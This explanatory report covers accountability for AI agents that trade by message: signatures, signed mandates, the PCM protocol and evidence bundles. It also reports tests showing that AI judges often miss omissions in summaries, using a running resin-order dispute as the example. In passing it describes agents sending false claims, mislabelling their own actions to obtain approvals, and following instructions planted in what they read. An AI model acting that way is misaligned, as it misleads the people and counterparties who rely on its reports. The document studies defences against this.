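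In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure that no central authority governs. A company can restrict its own agent or refuse to deal with unidentified ones, but it can't make an unknown counterparty keep a log. Reid and colleagues conclude that with each successive tier, controls depend less on what a company can do alone and more on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

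Email is an open network, so the resin companies start with very little common governance. A framework agreement would bring their trade closer to the federated tier and could also set out what evidence each company must keep.

### What a digital signature proves

When the supplier receives an order for 40 drums, it may want proof of four things:

- who sent the order
- whether the sender had authority to place it
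- whether the text is unchanged
- whether what it says happened did happen, for example that an engineer approved the 80 °C batch

A digital signature helps show who sent a message and that the text has not changed. The sender's computer calculates the signature from the message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact text. The supplier still has to know that the key belongs to the manufacturer and that nobody has stolen it.

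The signature doesn't show that the agent had authority to spend €36,000 or that an engineer approved anything. It is still valid if the email contains a false statement, omits the temperature rating, or results from instructions that an outsider planted in something the agent read.

If the supplier had signed the resin email, the manufacturer couldn't have removed the rating from its copy without invalidating the signature. That would have narrowed the dispute, but the supplier could still have signed two versions and sent only the one without the rating. Both signatures would be valid, so the arbitrator would also need evidence of which version the manufacturer received.

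Many mail servers sign outgoing email under a standard called DKIM. The signing key belongs to the company's domain, so the signature doesn't show whether an email came from the sales manager or from an agent using the same address. Under the A2A protocol, a company can sign its agent's Agent Card, but that signature doesn't cover the messages the agent sends.

### Identities and mandates

A company may run fifty copies of a purchasing agent, each for a few minutes. Its counterparty mainly needs to know which company is responsible for them, while the company needs to know which copy placed a particular order. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose a separate tool for each need. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal entity, such as a company. An agent ID identifies a particular instance of an agent and can include other information about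 it, such as a certification.

A mandate records what an agent may disclose, agree to or spend, which can't be determined just from knowing which company the agent represents. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes two payment protocols, AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, that use signed mandates to record who authorised a purchase, under what constraints, and when the authorisation expires.

Ghosh's own protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), uses the term "grant" for a mandate. Every grant starts with the approval of a named person, and an agent that passes a grant on can only narrow it. If the manufacturer's agent may pay up to €950 a drum, it can give another agent permission to pay up to €900 but not €1,000. It also can't extend the deadline in exchange for lowering the price limit. The original grant lasts at most 24 hours, partly because the current version of PCM has no way to revoke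 grants.

A grant can limit only the fields that a request contains. A grant for resin rated at 95 °C or higher would block an order for the 80 °C batch only if the order form had a field for the rating.

### A refund request that carries its evidence

In Ghosh's main example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81. It claims that a person called Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order and that the software tests for refunds passed. Under A2A alone, the receiving agent would have only the sender's word for this. PCM handles the request in four steps:

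1. The sending agent asks for a grant to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. This request goes to an attesting signer, a service that holds the keys and decides what the agent may do. The signer asks Alice.
2. The signer records the agent's request, the question to Alice and her answer in a log that the agent can't write to. It then issues the grant.
3. The agent writes its refund request and attaches the grant and the three records. The signer adds the time and a one-off number, then signs the message. It refuses to sign in any other agent's name.
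4. The receiving agent's software checks the signature, that the message is addressed to it and is not a repeat, that $120 is within the grant, and that the records support the claim. It doesn't need to contact the sender or the signer.

The log is a Merkle tree, which lets the recipient check a record without seeing the whole log. The signer calculates a hash of each record, a short code that would almost certainly change if the record did. It combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash remains, which it signs. To prove that a record is in the log, the sender supplies the hashes needed to recalculate the final one. This takes four hashes for the nine records in the refund example, and would take about 20 for a log of a million records.

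All three records are necessary because the agent names its own actions. It could ask Alice for permission to read a file, name that request "refund-81-approved", and, once she agrees, truthfully report that she approved "refund-81-approved". The linked records show what she was asked to approve.

The result is "accept", "accept-unproven" or "reject". In Ghosh's demonstration, the $120 request with proof of Alice's approval was accepted. Adding the claim about the tests, without evidence, changed the result to "accept-unproven", which means the recipient should treat the claim as the sender's word. A request for $500 and one with an altered record were both rejected.

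Whether a log proves a claim also depends on who recorded the event. If the agent runs the tests and reports that they passed, logging that report doesn't prove the claim. The claim is proven only if a separate program that the agent doesn't control runs the tests and records the result.

### Ten false messages that passed

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages generated with real software tests, web requests, file changes and approvals, all on one computer. Of these, 712 were false in some way, with faults that included invented approvals, altered records, expired grants and repeated messages. Ghosh also modelled the checks that other protocols allow a recipient to make.

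| Checks the recipient makes | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| A2A alone | 712 |
| Sender's web signature and a check for repeats | 682 |
| Proof that records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| AP2 purchase mandates | 504 |
| All three of these checks together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The web signature caught only 30 false messages, all of them repeats. It missed others because a sender can validly sign its own false claim. PCM accepted ten messages whose evidence was genuine but out of date. In five of them, the sender cited a passed test even though the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. A supplier could similarly cite a genuine import permit that has lapsed. Ghosh suggests that recipients reject evidence older than a set limit, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

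PCM met two of the four targets Ghosh set before the tests. It never treated an agent's own report as proof (72 of 72 claims), and two separately written checking programs agreed on all 926 messages. It missed the target of accepting no false messages, and it proved only 76 of the 78 honest claims that had independent evidence, short of the 99% target. In the other two claims, the agent had reached a website but got a "not found" error, which the system recorded as a failure.

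The figure of ten in 712 doesn't show how PCM would do against new kinds of deception, because Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, and retested PCM on mostly the same cases after fixing faults found in the first run. In that first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages. In some of these, the sender used approval for a smaller payment to support a larger one, such as a $5 approval for a $50 refund.

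The comparison also favours PCM. Ghosh built models of the other protocols from their specifications instead of running their software, and 450 of the false messages concerned tests, websites or files, which purchase mandates were never meant to cover.

### When the supplier runs the signer

The current version of PCM can prove four kinds of event: a test command succeeded, a named person approved an action, software reached a particular web address, or software wrote a file with particular contents. It could show that an engineer approved the resin order or that the supplier's software saved a data sheet with "80 °C" in it, but not that the resin withstands 80 °C.

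PCM also requires the recipient to trust whoever runs the signer. Between a company's own agents, PCM is a clear improvement because an agent that makes a mistake can't alter the record. It helps less between companies, because a supplier's signer isn't independent of the supplier, even if it is independent of the supplier's agent. Anyone at the supplier who obtained the signing key could invent records, approvals and grants.

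Outside witnesses can co-sign the state of the log, which makes it harder for the supplier to alter past records unnoticed. But they don't check whether a record was true when the supplier added it, and they don't co-sign messages or grants. The two companies could instead have a marketplace or another third party run the signer, if they can agree on one and pay for it.

### Evidence bundles for a later dispute

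PCM helps an agent decide whether to act on a message now. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a system that saves a bundle of evidence for each message, for use in a dispute that may arise much later, when the original systems may be offline or controlled by one party.

Their example has four messages: a doctor refers a patient to a consultant, the consultant's agent orders an MRI scan, the laboratory returns the result, and an agent submits a claim to the insurer. The table shows what each part of a bundle can establish.

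| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's signature | Who wrote the message | Whether anyone received it |
| Proof from a signed log | The log contains the message | Whether anyone received it |
| Witness's signature | The witness endorsed this state of the log | Whether everyone saw the same log |
| Proof of continuity | A later state of the log only added records | Whether everyone saw the same log |
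| Chain of permissions | The sender could act for someone else | Whether anyone completed the task |
| Receiver's signed receipt | The receiver's system admitted the message for processing | Whether anyone read or understood it |

The receipt would help most in the resin dispute. It identifies the exact message, so if the manufacturer's system had signed a receipt for the version with the 80 °C rating, the manufacturer couldn't credibly claim to have received only the other version. But the supplier can't create this evidence alone, because the manufacturer has to agree to issue receipts before a dispute arises.

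An auditor or arbitrator can check a bundle without contacting either company if they have the public keys, the list of required checks and, for the fullest check, a copy of the witnessed history of the log. Companies must therefore keep old public keys and the dates when they were valid, and whoever checks the bundle needs a trusted way to confirm that the keys are genuine. Checking an insurance claim also requires the bundle for the laboratory result that the claim relies on.

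The "policy" in the paper's title is the list of checks a bundle must pass, so "accept" means only that the bundle passed the checks on that list. In one test, Alshammari and Bahsi gave ten bundles permissions that belonged to a different message, and the program accepted all ten when permission checks were switched off. A company could exploit this by choosing a weaker list after a dispute began, so both sides should agree on the list in advance.

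With every check switched on, the program rejected all 17 damaged or incomplete bundles in the first set of tests. Genuine evidence used in the wrong place was harder to detect. When the researchers replaced the laboratory result behind an insurance claim with another genuine result for the same case and examination, an early version accepted the substitute in all 100 attempts. They then required each claim to include a signed reference to the exact result, and the corrected program rejected all 200 substitutions of this general kind. Similarly, if the supplier in the resin order had sent two offers, an acceptance of "your resin offer" could refer to either unless it included the hash of the one being accepted.

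These tests used invented healthcare cases and a single prototype. The witness had its own key but ran inside the same process as the log, so the tests don't show how well the design works with an independent witness.

### Traceability, confidentiality and cost

This evidence takes little storage space. The typical bundle was 4.6 to 6.9 kilobytes, depending on the type of message, and the shared log history added about 1.1 kilobytes per record. At roughly 6 kilobytes a message, a company that exchanged 10,000 messages a day would store about 22 gigabytes a year, not counting attachments or the agents' own working logs. PCM messages with one claim were similar in size, at 4 to 6 kilobytes, which is 7 to 13 times as large as the same request without proof.

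Checking takes more work. Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype took a median of 0.93 seconds to run all its checks on an insurance claim, or 0.35 seconds without checking the log's history. The prototype reads the entire history twice for each claim. In a separate test, extending the history from 80 to 1,200 records raised the time from 0.30 to 0.85 seconds. If the time kept rising at that rate, 100,000 records would take about 50 seconds. That is acceptable for an arbitrator but too slow for an agent that has to answer a carrier on the phone.

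PCM checks a message in about a millisecond, although the sender may first wait about a second for its evidence. These times aren't directly comparable with Alshammari and Bahsi's, because theirs include starting a new program for every check.

Confidentiality is the harder problem. Alshammari and Bahsi's design has no rules on who may see what in a bundle, and they leave versions that reveal less to future work. Until those exist, companies would have to decide by contract who can open a bundle and how long to keep it. In healthcare, a message can identify the patient's case even without the scan.

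PCM lets a sender reveal the details of one action while hiding the details of others. The recipient still learns who approved the request and how many records the log contains, which could indicate how busy the company's agents are.

The recipient also sees every grant in the chain. If the manufacturer's agent attaches a grant to pay up to €950 a drum, it proves its authority but also reveals its price limit. Narrowing the grant to €900 doesn't help, because the chain still includes the original. The manufacturer could keep the €950 limit internal, let the agents bargain, and then have a person approve a new grant for the agreed price. One extra approval is a small burden for a €36,000 order, but a freight broker that books hundreds of loads a day would lose much of the benefit of automation.

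## Checking that nothing material was left out

A signed log can prove that the supplier's email contained "80 °C", but not that the buyer's summary should have included it. A person or a program has to determine that by comparing the email with the summary and noticing what is missing.

### Why omissions are harder to find than inventions

A checker can find invented facts by looking in the email for support for each sentence of the summary. If the summary gives a rating of 95 °C and the email gives 80 °C, the checker reports an error. This method misses a rating that was left out, because the summary has no sentence about it to check. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the email, decide which facts the summary should contain, and search the summary for each one.

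A checker that sees only the summary can't tell whether anything material was left out. "40 drums at €900 each, delivery 6 July" is an incomplete summary of this offer, but the same words could fully summarise an ordinary one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states formally that even a reviewer who judged every item perfectly couldn't confirm that a list was complete without testing every possible item, because two different complete lists can both contain the items on it. Knowing how many items to expect would reveal that something was missing, but not what it was. A supplier could easily give that number by opening its email with "This offer has four conditions".

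Chen and colleagues also tested AI reviewers on 240 lists of words that share a meaning. They added two wrong words to each list, removed two right ones, or left it unchanged. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A model with 72 billion parameters restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for every list that was already complete. Some of those additions may have been real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacked.

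Repeated review can therefore give false confidence. If each round only removes false statements, the text becomes more accurate but no more complete.

Models often miss omissions even when they have the original text to compare against. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a poem, a number sequence or a set of code changes, along with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71% on F1, a score that falls when a model misses a line or wrongly reports one. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. When the researchers inserted unrelated lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code.

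Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every deleted line, but it couldn't check a summary, because a summary changes the wording throughout.

### A test on clinical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in medicine. AI "scribes" draft notes from recorded consultations, and a second model, called a judge, often checks the note against the transcript. The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools. One of the judges they tested is a Composo product, and they designed one of the two methods that worked best.

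They needed notes with a known gap. Doctors' own notes were no use as an answer key, because an AI audit found that all 98 of them differed materially from their transcripts. The researchers therefore built the test from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three AI critics audited the list.
2. A model corrected the doctor's note to match the list.
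3. A model marked every place where the note stated a chosen fact.
4. The researchers removed the fact, and models from two different companies checked that it was gone and that the note still read naturally.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 55 of 126 attempts failed the final check. The finished test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 clean ones. Of the 293 omissions, 150 left no trace of the fact, 86 left a fragment, and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

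Fox and colleagues first used eight simple judges to compare each faulty note with its clean version. The judges ranked the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of cases when it had an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it had an omission, where chance would give 50%. In real use there is no clean version to compare with. Without one, the best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

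They also tried three wordings of Composo's own judge.

| Instruction about omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are not errors (the original) | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| No instruction | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Report clinically significant omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the sentence that excused omissions didn't help. Telling the judge to report them did, but it still missed three-quarters.

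Listing the transcript's facts first and then checking the note for each one worked better. In the researchers' own method, one model lists the facts without seeing the note, another removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance, and a third checks whether the note contains each fact. The system flags a note if any critical fact is missing. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and only 2.7% of the clean ones, and it named the missing fact. The researchers also tested a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser, that told a model to list the facts and then check them. It worked poorly until they gave the model a larger reasoning budget, after which it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones.

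Requiring a judge to answer separately on each fact helped more than giving it the list of facts. In a smaller test, the list raised the judge's rate of correct comparisons from 57% to 63%, and requiring an answer on each fact raised it to 79%. Averaging those answers into one score lost most of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average.

Both methods failed when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. One flagged none of those 57 notes and the other flagged four. The researchers' method was also worse than simple judges at detecting added or altered facts, so a company would need a separate check for those.

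The detection rates changed sharply on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The researchers' method flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no fault. The single prompt flagged 85% of the first group and 44% of the second. With a new threshold, it flagged 32% and 5%.

### From clinical notes to business email

Omissions are probably also hard to spot in business messages, since they were hard to spot in word lists, poems and code. The percentages will almost certainly be different, because they differed even between two sets of clinical notes.

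Checking emails should be easier in one respect, because a 200-word sales offer contains far fewer facts than a medical consultation and the supplier has already put its conditions in writing. Judging which facts are important may be harder. Without written rules, two models hardly agreed on which clinical details were critical (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), while two graders using a written rubric reached 0.66. Most doctors would call a missing drug allergy critical for any patient, but an 80 °C rating matters only to a buyer whose part gets hotter than that, so each company would have to write its own rubric, perhaps for each product.

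The choice of model also matters. Most of the simple judges ran on one GPT model with reasoning switched off. A Gemini model asked simply to check completeness flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the clean ones, close to the results of the researchers' more elaborate method.

### Fields to fill in or mark as absent

A form makes some omissions visible by reserving a place for each expected fact. The resin purchase might use this one:

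| Required field | Entry from the supplier's email |
|---|---|
| Quantity and price | 40 drums at €900 each |
| Freight | Extra, amount not stated |
| Delivery date | 6 July 2026 |
| Conditions on delivery | Import permit renewed by 19 June |
| Temperature rating | 80 °C, usual grade 95 °C |
| Offer lapses | 17:00 on 12 June 2026, time zone not stated |
| Buyer's operating temperature | Not stated |

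The purchasing officer would now see the lower rating. The "not stated" entries are just as useful, because they show the officer what to ask the supplier and the engineers. A program could block the acceptance until someone has dealt with those entries.

Fu and colleagues found that marking each gap with a placeholder raised the models' scores by 35.7% on average. They knew where to put the placeholders because they had made the gaps themselves, but the designer of a form has to guess which facts might go missing.

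Models can also fill in forms badly. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a model had to pick out which of 15 words fitted a rule. The larger Qwen model's F1 score was 0.40 when it answered in free form, 0.53 when it filled in a checkbox for every word, and 0.76 when it judged the words one at a time. A tool may therefore do better if it completes each field in a separate step. Reasoning can also help, as it raised GPT-5.1's score on a similar task from 0.67 to 0.98.

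A model might also guess the usual "95 °C". Requiring a quotation from the email beside each entry would expose such guesses, as long as the tool is allowed to answer "not stated".

### Listing the conditions before summarising

A form can't anticipate every unusual condition, so a tool can list every condition, exception, deadline and expression of doubt in the email before it writes the summary, then check the summary against the list.

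Fox and colleagues tested such lists for checking notes but not for writing them, so it is unclear how many omissions the lists would prevent. In 27 consultations for which people had written their own lists, the model found 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed. It listed about 42 facts per consultation, compared with 24 in the people's lists. A cruder method that used some 62 unaudited facts flagged nearly every clean note. A tool could also list the rating and still leave it out of a short summary.

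Ordinary code can do part of the listing by extracting every number, date and time, and every sentence containing words such as "if", "unless", "subject to" or "extra". It would probably find all four qualifiers in the resin email but miss a remark like "this batch comes from our older line", because nobody can write "material to this buyer" as a simple rule. Chen and colleagues' results support using code where a rule can be given. Models scored at least 0.98 when they wrote a given rule as code for a program to apply, while the same models scored between 0.26 and 0.48 when they listed the matching words themselves.

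### Copying figures and clauses word for word

Exact copying stops the tool from softening a qualifier. If the summary has to quote "lapses at 17:00 on 12 June", the tool can't turn it into "please confirm by 12 June". A program can check that every quotation appears in the email, which is much easier than judging whether a paraphrase is fair. Zeng's strong model lost no facts when told to convey them all and copy the figures exactly.

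The tool still has to select the right passage. A quotation can also lose its context. For example, an officer who sees only "80 °C" won't learn from it that the usual grade withstands 95 °C.

Copying a figure doesn't ensure that a model uses it properly either. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) describes AI reviewers that could override another agent's decision. When the reviewers had to copy out a key figure for the option they recommended, exactly correct decisions over 288 cases rose from 24 to 34 for a Mistral model but fell from 23 to 17 for a Qwen model. The Mistral model also failed to follow the longer answer format in 38 replies.

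### Attaching the source record

Linking a summary to the original email takes almost no effort, and every other check on the summary depends on having that email. The link also lets a tool write from the full record, which reduced losses in Liu's games. But a link helps only if someone follows it and reads the email carefully. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them still found only about half of the omissions.

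An AI reviewer may add little when the record already contains a clear answer. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), two models with access to a registry checked whether answers relied on documents that were still in force. Neither did better than a simple lookup in the same registry. When the researchers deleted half of the registry's links, the models recovered some of them from the documents' text but lost about as many correct detections elsewhere. A company that keeps specifications in a database should therefore use ordinary code to compare the 80 °C rating with the required one, and use the language model only for free text.

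### Read-back

In read-back, the recipient repeats the terms and the sender confirms or corrects them. Pilots do this with instructions from air traffic control. It is well suited to catching omissions because the sender knows what the message should contain.

Hospitals have tested read-back between people. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004), laboratory staff who phoned in urgent results asked the recipient to repeat them, and found 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5%. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) covers nine hospitals that introduced a standard handover in which the receiving doctor restates the main points. Medical errors fell by 23%, and handovers took about as long as before. The programme also included training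 and written templates, and the study had no control group, so read-back may account for only part of the improvement.

AI could easily defeat the purpose of a read-back. A person who repeats a test result shows what they heard, but a tool that copies the terms from the supplier's email would produce a perfect read-back even if the officer had never seen the rating. The read-back therefore has to be written from whatever the officer relied on. If that was the summary, the reply would be "40 drums of resin, €36,000 in total, delivery 6 July", and the sales manager could see that the freight, the permit and the rating were missing.

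The manager also has to see the full read-back. If the supplier's summariser shortens the reply to "Buyer accepts", the missing terms go unnoticed again. Two companies could avoid this by exchanging the read-back as a form and using code to compare the fields.

### Questions from the recipient

A question can bring out facts that the sender didn't know the buyer needed. Asking first worked well in Chu and Shen's experiments, where the agent knew what it was missing. A company can routinely ask about differences from the last order and add other questions, such as "What would make this product unsuitable at 90 °C?" This question discloses the buyer's operating temperature, but that usually does little harm.

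The answer has to come from a reliable record or a person who knows. In Rafi and colleagues' test, the system often made up an answer when its record didn't contain one. Answering questions also takes the supplier time, and a buyer who sends twenty with every order may get careless answers.

### Which safeguards would save the resin order

The buyer's summary or the supplier's draft can leave out the rating. The rating can also be wrong from the start, for example if the supplier's file lists the batch at 95 °C.

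| Safeguard | Lost in the buyer's summary | Lost in the supplier's draft | Wrong in the supplier's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Caught, if there is a field for the rating | Caught as "not stated" | Missed |
| Listing conditions first | Probably caught | Caught only if the supplier lists them from the manager's notes | Missed |
| Word-for-word copying | Caught only if the tool selects that sentence | Caught only if the supplier's tool copies it from the notes | Missed |
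| Link to the email | Caught only if the officer reads the email | Missed | Missed |
| Read-back | Caught if the manager checks the reply | Caught if the manager remembers the rating or checks the notes | Missed |
| Question about differences | Caught if the supplier answers correctly | Caught if the supplier answers correctly | Missed |

Comparing the messages would not reveal the wrong entry in the supplier's file, because they would all agree with it. The buyer would have to test a sample of the resin.

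### What human reviewers miss

People don't seem to have the same particular trouble spotting omissions, but they miss many errors of every kind. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the other errors.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, makes this worse. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found the bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. People also monitored automation less well when they had other tasks to do, as staff in most purchasing departments do. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can overload human oversight faster than people can intervene.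 An officer who has to approve 200 AI summaries a day will probably approve them by habit.

A company can reduce the number of messages its reviewers check by sorting messages by how much is at stake and how easily they can be reversed. A request for a brochure needs no review, but an acceptance of a €36,000 offer does, because the company may be unable to withdraw it. A clarifying question about the same offer is much safer, since a mistake in it doesn't commit anyone to anything. Price alone is a poor guide, because a problem with a €200 seal can stop a production line.

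The sorting shouldn't depend on the AI summary, because a summary that leaves out a risk also makes the message look harmless. Safer signals include the order value in the purchasing system, a change of product code, and whether the reply would bind the company.

Planted errors can show how much reviewers catch. Schmidtová and colleagues put two in each annotator's set of ten hotel descriptions. One was a claim that a Dubai hotel had a view across the Hudson River. Most annotators failed these checks, while two of the AI models passed. Both errors added false information, so a company worried about omissions would have to delete conditions from real summaries and see whether reviewers notice.

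Such a test needs enough cases. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted omissions, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. The test also needs some summaries with nothing removed, to reveal false alarms. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that annotators marked correct statements as errors when they couldn't quickly find the supporting text. Someone also has to restore the deleted conditions before anyone acts on the summaries.

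Even a careful test may overstate how well reviewers spot omissions in ordinary work. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading emails is a different task, but reviewers may similarly miss a larger share of omissions when omissions are rare.

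### Whether checking uses up the time saved

If the officer reads every email to check its summary, the summaries save no time. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word email takes 50 seconds to read and a 29-word summary takes 7. For 200 emails a day, reading only the summaries would save almost two and a half hours.

But if only ten of those emails contain requests for the company to commit to something, reading those ten in full takes about seven minutes more than reading their summaries. At a labour cost of €60 an hour, the extra 43 seconds on the resin email cost about 70 cents. Reading it in full is worth that if it reduces the chance of wasting €36,000 by at least one in 50,000.

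Automatic checks are cheap but miss many omissions. In Fox and colleagues' study, the simple judges cost as little as half a cent per note, the single prompt 4.6 cents, and the researchers' own method 45 cents. Suppose 20 of the day's 200 summaries lack a material fact and the checks perform as they did on the constructed notes. The researchers' method would cost $90 a day, catch about five of the 20 and raise about five false alarms. The single prompt would cost about $9, catch seven and raise 11 false alarms. If false alarms were as common as they were on the commercial notes before the threshold was reset, the single prompt would wrongly flag about 80 summaries a day, and staff would soon ignore it.

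A summary saves more time when the document is long, but checking it in full also takes longer. A 40-page supply contract of 16,000 words, for example, takes more than an hour to read. The officer could instead check a dozen required fields, each with a quotation and a link to its clause, in perhaps ten minutes, but could still miss a condition outside those fields. If the company can't easily leave the contract, reading all of it may be worth the hour.
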